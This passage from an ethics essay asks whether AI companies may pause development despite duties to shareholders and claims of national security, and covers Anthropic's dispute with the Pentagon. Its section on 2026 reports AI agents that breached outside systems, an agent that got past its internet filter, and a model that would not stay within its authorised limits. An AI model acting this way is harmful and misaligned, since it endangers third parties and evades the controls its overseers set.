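This helps less when the risk is small or people disagree about it. The community does not forbid every risk to strangers, since it lets investors own railways and chemical plants, which sometimes kill people. It has not settled what it expects of AI companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite. Many of the 57 per cent may still want companies to keep building AI under tighter rules. When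 expectations are this unclear, a manager has to judge for himself what they require, and Friedman could again ask who chose him to do so.

### What shareholders can lose

The trustee argument for governments depends heavily on how much citizens stand to lose. If their country is conquered, they may lose their freedom or their lives, and most of them cannot leave. A shareholder who dislikes a company's cautious policy can sell her shares. She cannot lose more than she paid for them, and she can spread her savings over many companies so that one failure costs her little.

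Selling and diversifying do not protect everyone. Until a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, its investors may struggle to find a buyer, and employees often hold much of their wealth in the firm they work for. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that AI stocks have accounted for nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A slowdown across the industry would therefore hurt ordinary pension savers. But people often accept smaller pensions for public purposes, for example when they vote for higher taxes or stricter safety rules. A government that asked them to accept conquest would be demanding a far greater sacrifice.

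A diversified shareholder may also have her own reasons to want restraint. Through her pension fund she probably owns small parts of banks, airlines and hospital chains. If one company's AI model helped criminals shut those businesses down, she could lose more on them than she gained from the AI company, and the shutdowns would disrupt the country she lives in. McMahan argued that disarmament might serve citizens better than the arsenal meant to protect them. Similarly, a manager who considered everything his shareholders care about, not just the share price, might find that they would be better off if he slowed down.

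A company's bankruptcy falls well short of what Walzer called a supreme emergency, though executives sometimes describe competition as a fight for survival. Walzer denied this exception to the rules of war even to a country about to lose a province. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors would take what was left, somebody would probably buy its models and machines, and most of its engineers would find other jobs. Some employees would lose their savings, which is a serious harm, but nobody would be enslaved or massacred.

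The leading companies may not be close to bankruptcy anyway. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company needs before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis for his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised 141 billion dollars and still holds 131 billion. Anthropic lost 80.7 billion dollars in the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose, and that cash flow was positive.

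The danger comes from Anthropic's contracts for computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly 800 billion dollars. The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives 475 billion over the next decade and adds that Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slow growth could lead to default. Anthropic could easily survive a pause of a few weeks, but it might not survive one of several years. But it signed the contracts itself, so being unable to afford a pause would be a poor excuse for not pausing, especially if it knew about the risks when it signed.

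Some people defend a careful company's survival on grounds unrelated to its owners. They say the public has an interest in keeping it at the front, because careless rivals would set the pace if it failed. This argument needs evidence that the company behaves better than the ones that would replace it, and that evidence weakens each time the company relaxes a precaution to keep up.

### What the law allows

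Under the business judgment rule, American courts will not normally overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal interest in the outcome. Merton, in *Fiduciary Duty and Social Responsibility*, describes the directors' duty to shareholders as a protection against grossly incompetent decisions and conflicts of interest. Few decisions to pause for safety would be grossly incompetent or involve a conflict of interest.

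In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued over the refusal of Philip Wrigley, who ran the team, to install floodlights for night games. The shareholder claimed that the team was losing money because Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood around the stadium. An Illinois court dismissed the suit and observed that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the club too.

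This reasoning also limits directors' freedom. Goodpaster notes that the rule requires directors to reason from the company's long-term economic interest. Myron Steele, a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are legally based, writes in *The Moral Underpinnings of Delaware's Modern Corporate Fiduciary Duties* that directors' duties are meant partly to encourage them to increase the company's value. So a director may stop a training run because an accident would bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. She takes a greater legal risk if she announces that stopping will leave the owners permanently poorer and that this does not matter.

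Delaware reduced that risk in 2013 by creating the public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty resembles the multi-fiduciary approach that Goodpaster criticised, and it allows directors to give safety more weight than profit. However, only stockholders can sue over the balance, so the people whom directors endanger by neglecting safety cannot enforce the duty in court.

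OpenAI had to accept a stricter rule. It began as a charity, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general announced that October that she would not object, on conditions that included a rule for directors: on questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the parent charity also kept the power to halt a model's release. On these questions, then, OpenAI's directors cannot use the shareholder version of the trustee argument, which rests on a duty to protect those interests. But someone has to decide which questions concern safety or security, and the speed at which OpenAI trains its next model could be a safety question or a commercial one.

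Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

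These arrangements answer much of Friedman's complaint about taxation. An investor who buys Anthropic's stock after reading about them has agreed to own part of a company that may put other things before her returns, much as the founders of Friedman's hospital did. Anthropic also warns investors of specific costs in its filing. The New Republic quotes a passage in which the company says it may have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". NDTV Profit reports a warning that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures.

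CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the opposite warning, that new models may arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will hold back a model that proves dangerous but will not slow down in general while its rivals carry on.

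### Competitors with a government above them

The third step of the argument, that rivals will take whatever a restrained actor gives up, applies differently to American AI companies than to countries, because Congress can pass a rule that binds all the companies, whether or not they ask for one. Hobbes thought that sovereigns live with one another as people would without any government, because no common power can make them keep their promises. Washington and Moscow, for example, had no higher authority that could disarm them both at once.

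In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath distinguishes "administered" transactions, which take place inside a firm under cooperative norms, from "market" transactions, in which firms compete. A manager who tricked a colleague out of a bonus would wrong him, but a shopkeeper may cut her prices knowing that the shop next door will probably close. Heath thinks competitors may act with more self-interest than colleagues because the market has checks and balances that are absent inside a firm.

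By this reasoning, an AI company may undercut a rival's prices or release a better product, even if the rival fails as a result. Customers can compare the products, and the law forbids fraud. But suppose a company skips its safety tests to beat a rival to market, and a criminal uses its model to design a pathogen. The people who fall ill took no part in any sale, so they could not protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Elsewhere Heath argues that companies should not profit from market failures such as pollution, and a risk to outsiders that prices don't reflect is also a market failure.

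Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that ordinary moral norms can accommodate competitive behaviour and that Heath fails to show that competition has a morality of its own. Both views allow a shopkeeper to take her neighbour's customers, but neither implies that a company may endanger outsiders because its competitors do.

The rules that could protect outsiders are still limited. The CNAS researchers note that each company decides for itself how to guard its models against misuse. They recommend that policymakers make AI companies more transparent, clarify who is liable for accidents, support insurance markets and use government purchases to reward safe products. These measures would make carelessness more expensive for every American company at once, so none would have to hold back alone. The researchers also want antitrust guidance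 on when companies may coordinate on safety, because without it an agreement among competitors to slow down could look like a cartel.

Being careful does not always put a company at a competitive disadvantage, even now. CNAS expects governments and large businesses to be more risk-averse than consumers, who know less about the products and do not bear all the harm. A company that sells mainly to banks might therefore gain customers by being careful. The pressure to be careful is probably weakest when a company uses its best models only for its own work, because there are no customers to satisfy and outsiders can see very little.

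American law does not bind laboratories in China, so competition with Chinese companies is more like the rivalry between states. But a shareholder who loses money to a Chinese competitor has still suffered a commercial loss, and her government can respond. CNAS suggests restricting Chinese companies' access to the American market where security risks justify it.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised commitment therefore lapses when the race is close,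 which is when pausing would hurt the company most and the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

Anthropic still withheld a finished product soon afterwards. According to CNAS, the company announced in April that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and decided not to release the model publicly.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training its latest models for deployment. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement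 learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

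OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to an agent in training that got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would suspend other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It set no end date and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

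These pauses are weak evidence that a company will sacrifice its owners' money for safety. Both companies had lost control of agents that then attacked outsiders, which exposed the companies to lawsuits and new regulation. Their directors could therefore defend each pause as good for the company in the long run. A pause that plainly cost the owners money, when no accident had forced the company to act, would be stronger evidence.

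Public revenue figures do not show how much the pauses cost. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and reports in mid-August put the figure at just over 40 billion dollars. Even if both figures are right, they mainly reflect models already on sale, and the cost of delaying a model would appear later. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 16.8 billion dollars, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz calls this a slowdown and attributes it mostly to customers preferring rivals' models and to concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from one of its models.

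On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will do the rest only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Three days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. A voluntary agreement might therefore have left out Meta, one of the largest American developers, whereas a law would not have needed Zuckerberg's consent.

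## When a company may invoke national-security reasons

AI executives often defend a fast pace by pointing to China rather than to their shareholders, saying that their own country would be less safe if they slowed down. Whether a company may give this reason depends on what it uses the reason for.

A company can invoke national security in three ways. It can weigh the country's safety alongside profit, its customers' needs and its other concerns. It can cite the country's safety to justify its work to people whom that work endangers without their consent. Or it can claim a legal power that belongs to the state, such as the power to withhold evidence from a court. Similarly, a passer-by who sees a swimmer in distress needs no one's permission to treat that as a reason to act. If he races a boat through other bathers to reach the swimmer, he owes them a justification, and he has no authority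 to close the beach.

Companies and their staff raise few problems when they weigh national security in their own decisions. A board needs no mandate to turn down an investor because it distrusts the government behind him, and an engineer needs none to choose defence work because she worries about Taiwan. It is harder for a company to justify building a more capable model on national-security grounds, because the model can expose strangers to dangers that they had no chance to refuse.

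### How AI companies have used the reason

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the argument at the greatest length. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, meaning systems more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields. The coalition would expand its own AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

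In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explains the fear behind the plan. He thinks that if one state's military owned powerful AI, which he imagines as a country of geniuses in a data centre, states with nothing similar could not defend themselves. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter, because such a system might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added in June that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

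A critic in Current Affairs calls this picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to strengthening the American military when the president had just invaded another country. Amodei partly anticipates the objection. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and says they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

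These essays mostly ask for government action, such as export controls on chips. A company may make such requests, since anyone may tell a government what would make the country safer. But Amodei (2026) also uses national security to explain why Anthropic builds advanced models at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that not building the technology would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though he adds that building it too fast is reckless. This argument uses the safety of democracies to help justify a danger that the company itself creates.

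Other companies have cited national security to ask for lighter rules. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes two of the replies. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition and said policy decisions would determine its outcome. OpenAI wanted the federal government to relieve companies of state laws that it considered burdensome and said would benefit China. It also argued that national security was at stake in fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. OpenAI said the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies could not.

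In its reply, Google likewise asked for freedom to train on copyrighted work and complained that some export rules burdened American cloud companies too heavily. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, government tests of models for dangerous abilities, and better security at AI companies. The two companies thus drew opposite conclusions about chip controls from the same competition with China, so citing that competition does not show which policy would make Americans safer.

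### Speed, rules and the buffer

Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the companies' belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts that AI raises real security problems, but argues that deregulation could solve them only if the country's lead lasted, if rules greatly slowed companies, and if being ahead without safeguards made the country safer on balance.

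He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country might give up lasting protections for an advantage of a few months. Well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. A country that abandons safeguards soon exposes itself to disinformation and cyberattacks, later to biological weapons that are easier to make, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

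The point about lasting protections is hard to answer. But a percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of military strength, and Abiri's claim about regulation is weaker than it sounds. Much of the research linking rules to innovation concerns environmental law, as he acknowledges, and what holds for a well-designed rule may not hold for fifty inconsistent state laws. He also says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves companies and politicians. That is a reason to be suspicious of it but does not make it false, and the same is true of Karp's argument about defence work.

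The companies' best reply comes from Amodei, who argues that democracies can have both safety and a lead. He says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. If democracies refuse to sell it chips and chipmaking machines, they gain a few years to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. Laws and industry standards would govern the race among the democracies' own companies. By June Amodei wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block the release of a dangerous model.

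This reply meets much of Abiri's critique, because it uses the lead to make room for regulation. It also gives a reason to care about short leads. If AI systems help to design their successors, a country that is slightly ahead at the critical time might stay ahead permanently. But the same acceleration could leave the builders unable to control the systems, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The physicist Tegmark concludes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests. He worries that nobody knows how to control the systems that the winner of such a race would own.

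Extra time to develop AI carefully helps only if companies use it that way. An executive who says that export controls give his company this time should be able to say what the company did with it. Amodei reports that American policymakers have largely rejected his proposals, so companies may have much less extra time than he hoped.

### What one company's pause would cost the country

How much a company's pause reduces its country's lead depends largely on its domestic competitors. In an invented example, an American company is one month ahead of its nearest domestic competitor and seven months ahead of its foreign rival. It pauses for six months while the others continue. By the end, the domestic competitor is five months ahead of the paused company, and the foreign rival is one month behind it. The country's lead has fallen from seven months to six.

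If the substitute had started eight months behind, then after the pause it would still be two months behind the leader and the foreign rival would be one month behind, so the country's lead would have fallen to one month. The table also includes a case in which both American companies pause, for instance because a law requires it.

| Illustrative six-month pause | Country's lead afterwards | Delay to the world's best model |
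|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses alone, substitute 1 month behind | 6 months | 1 month |
| Leader pauses alone, substitute 8 months behind | 1 month | 6 months |
| Both American companies pause, substitute 1 month behind | 1 month | 6 months |

If the leading AI company pauses alone, it sets its country back by the length of the pause or by its lead over its closest domestic competitor, whichever is shorter. In the example, the pause also delays the world's best model by the same amount. A pause by an easily replaced company therefore does little to harm its country or improve safety. Its executives cannot consistently claim both that a pause would expose the country and that it would be pointless because competitors would carry on.

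Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He makes a separate claim that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. The first claim implies that Anthropic could pause alone without much reducing the American lead. The second is a much better argument against a general halt, but only governments could impose one.

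The company may lose far more than the country. In the first row, the company goes from one month ahead of its substitute to five months behind, a loss of six months, while the country loses one month. This gives the company's executives a motive to describe a commercial loss as a national one.

A pause by one company can also do good that the table leaves out. If the company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them ends those break-ins whatever its competitors do. The pause can also do harm if a more careless substitute takes over.

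The example relies on two doubtful assumptions, that every company advances at the same constant speed and that no knowledge leaks between them. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A company with this advantage could make up some of the months it lost to a pause.

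A rival may copy American models by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies all paused, a rival that relied on distillation would soon have no newer models to copy, so the pause would shorten the American lead by less than six months. But if the rival can steal a model's weights, most of that lead could disappear overnight, whether or not the companies paused.

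Published estimates suggest that a seven-month foreign gap is realistic. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. Parrack describes a lead of a few months. These estimates rely mainly on released models, so they could understate the American lead when a company withholds its best one. They are still much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen. The pauses that companies completed in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks.

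Months may also be the wrong measure of the American lead over China. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that computing power matters more, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in factories, offices and military systems. A company that slowed its research but kept selling its models would not reduce that advantage. The argument assumes that export controls will keep working and that extra copies are useful, but it weakens the claim that every month of research is vital.

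### Four tests

People whom an AI company endangers can test its national-security justification by asking how much difference the company's work makes to security, whether the company applies the justification consistently, whether it has the authority to invoke it, and whether security also counts in favour of restraint.

The marginal effect of a company's act is the difference it makes to the country's safety, given what everyone else would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it is, how long it would last, and why a small advantage in AI models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

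OpenAI's national-security argument about copyright depends on how much a rule would delay American companies. A ban on unlicensed training would bind all of them, so no other American company could make up the loss, and Chinese developers might ignore the ban. But a duty to pay authors might cost American companies money without delaying them by many months. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and it has stayed among the leading companies. The settlement does not show what general licensing would cost, because the judge had found training on lawfully bought books to be fair use. Still, OpenAI's argument needs an estimate of the delay, and authors can reasonably ask for one before they give up payment for the country's sake.

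A company that believes its own security warnings should act consistently with them, even when that costs it money. Anthropic's support for strict export controls and protection against distillation is weak evidence of sincerity, because both also hold back its Chinese competitors. Giving up revenue is better evidence. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He has also written that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. These are the company's own figures, but they describe real costs.

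Of these tests, the industry does worst on protecting model weights. Parrack, citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, writes that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. If a company hurries to build a model before China does but stores it where Chinese spies could steal it, China may end up with the model too. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection of weights. Until it does, a company can spend more on security and train more slowly while its security catches up.

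A company that fails this test could still be right about China, just as a smoker can be right that smoking kills. But outsiders usually can't check a company's confidential forecasts, and its willingness to make sacrifices for its beliefs is one of the few things they can observe.

A company's authority to invoke national-security reasons depends on whether a government has asked for its work. President Truman asked DuPont by letter to take on the Savannah River project. AI companies have general statements. For example, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who declines to slow companies down has allowed their speed, but he has not asked any of them to train a particular model or judged that its dangers are worth accepting. Even if he made a specific request, he could speak only for Americans,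 although people in Lagos would run some of the same risks.

Anthropic's position makes the test harder for it to avoid. In a paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says that responsibility for shaping the technology should rest with democratically elected governments. Amodei writes that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state, and that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such powerful systems. So a company should advise public officials on what the country needs and let them decide how much danger to accept. A company that relies on officials' judgement when they favour speed will also find it awkward to reject that judgement when it goes against the company, as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic.

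The last test is whether the company has considered the security reasons for restraint. CNAS lists three American security interests in AI: preventing misuse while gaining the benefits, keeping systems under control, and staying ahead of rivals. It warns that pausing until every risk is resolved could weaken the country against adversaries, but also that racing could lead companies to neglect misuse and control. CNAS wants policy to advance all three interests together, but a company that mentions only the rivalry with China leaves out two of them.

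OpenAI's agents provided the clearest case in the summer of 2026. According to Parrack, besides attacking Hugging Face, they turned a German software wiki into a message board, used access keys they had found online to pull data from the US Census, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Officials would have called this a security threat if a foreign intelligence service had done it, so OpenAI could hardly cite the country's security as a reason to keep those agents running.

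Restraint might not even slow a company down much. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and he thinks a steadier pace might match or beat a sprint. Amodei likewise claims that pacing need not mean giving up the American lead, but his plan depends on coordination among companies and eventually among governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

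Rivals' fears are another reason for companies to be careful about invoking national security. Patell and Guest warn that a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage, and they argue that reassuring that rival would serve American interests. They cite Cold War precedents in which the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. The reassurance they propose is a credible promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, so their argument does not require any company to stop building AI. But an executive who publicly describes his models as the means to American dominance makes such a promise harder to believe.

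### Legal standing that belongs to the state

A company that passed all four tests would have a serious justification, but it would gain no legal powers. In the American case *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows had sued the government over the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and recognised a privilege for state secrets, which it said belongs to the government and "can neither be claimed nor waived by a private party". The head of the department concerned must claim it formally after considering the matter personally.

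If an AI company's model caused an accident and the victims sued, the company could not refuse to produce its safety tests by arguing that China might read them. It could ask the judge to protect its trade secrets, or ask the government to claim the state secrets privilege. The government claimed the privilege in a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that five men accused of helping to plan the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because of that claim, by six votes to five.

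Even the government's claims deserve scrutiny. When the report on the 1948 crash became public decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and, they said, no military secrets.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives contractors a defence of their own, though it still depends on government decisions. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outward and would not move against the water pressure. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

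Justice Scalia's opinion distinguishes this from an order for standard helicopters by model number. If they happened to have outward-opening hatches, he wrote, nobody could say the government had a significant interest in that feature. Most military purchases of a general AI model resemble that order, because the company designed the model for all its customers. An AI company would have a better claim to the defence if it built a system to the Pentagon's detailed requirements and disclosed every relevant fault it had found.

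Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union also reserves national security to states, as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The clause divides power between the Union and its members, so it does not address companies, but it gives them no share of the responsibility. A government's security purpose does not automatically free companies from EU law either. In the *Privacy International* case (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when Britain required telecoms companies to pass customers' data to its intelligence agencies.

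Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption can therefore cover private companies. According to the Act's preamble, however, the rules still apply to a system that its provider supplies for both military and civilian purposes. A frontier company that sells to a defence ministry is therefore not exempt from the rules on what it also sells to banks and hospitals.

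## When a company may disregard national-security reasons

A company lacks a state's legal powers, but officials may still tell it that the country's safety depends on what it does next. It might disregard them by not considering security, by judging that something else outweighs it, or by refusing a demand that officials make on security grounds. A government can rarely justify any of these, because it has a duty to protect its people. A company has no such duty or mandate, which gives it more freedom than a government in some situations and less in others.

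### Leaving security out of account

Most businesses never think about national defence, and nobody blames them. A bakery can close for August without considering the effect on deterrence. Governments handle defence partly so that businesses don't have to, just as a town appoints lifeguards partly so that other people can lie on the beach and read.

An AI company may not disregard national-security reasons when its own models could help somebody attack a power station or design a pathogen. The company would be helping to cause the harm, so it has to consider these threats with or without a mandate to protect national security. Anthropic did this with Mythos, its model that finds software flaws. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California records in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let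 outsiders use the model.

No single company creates the rivalry with China, and how carefully a company should consider that rivalry depends on how much its decision could affect it. If another American company is only a month behind, the board could reasonably approve a two-week pause without studying Chinese laboratories. If the nearest American competitor is eight months behind, a board that never asked how a pause might harm the country would be careless with other people's safety. A mandate to protect national security would also require the company to look for threats it had nothing to do with.

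### Judging security outweighed

Under the trustee argument, officials may not sacrifice citizens' safety to their own scruples, because they hold that safety in trust. A company's directors do not, so they may stop work for reasons that would be unacceptable in a president. DuPont, for example, left Hanford against the Secretary of War's wishes, and few people would say it owed the country another decade there.

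But because a company has no duty to defend a people, it also lacks an excuse that governments had. A government that kept a dangerous arsenal could say that it had no right to leave its people undefended. An executive who trains a model that he fears nobody can control has no people to defend, so he needs the same justification as anyone else who endangers strangers. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that even a government's duty to protect its people could not justify an intention to kill the innocent. That prohibition also binds a company, which has no such duty to set against it. So when the danger comes from a company's own work, the lack of this duty makes it easier to justify stopping and harder to justify continuing.

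A company's lack of a public mandate counts against it when its decision settles a question for everyone else. Suppose only one firm can make software that stops drone attacks on cities, and its directors withhold it because they think the risk of misuse outweighs the protection. They are entitled to worry about their part in any misuse, but they have also decided that millions of people will go without protection, and those people cannot vote them out. If four other firms sold similar software, officials could buy it elsewhere, and the directors would be deciding only for their own firm.

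It also matters what kind of judgement the company is making. A developer probably knows better than a general how often its model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. But it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up to catch terrorists, and elected legislatures exist to settle questions like that. Anthropic's two refusals to the Pentagon involved both kinds of judgement.

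### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. According to Lin's order, Anthropic let the military do things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force, and awarded it a two-year contract in July 2025.

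That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

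Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

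The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

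| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on the military's national-security systems | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
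| Whether openly limiting a product counts | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found no support for the Pentagon's initial claim that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it, switch it off or see what soldiers type into it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. The government gave up much of this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin ruled that the officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. She added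 that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, but that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

### The Pentagon's case at its strongest

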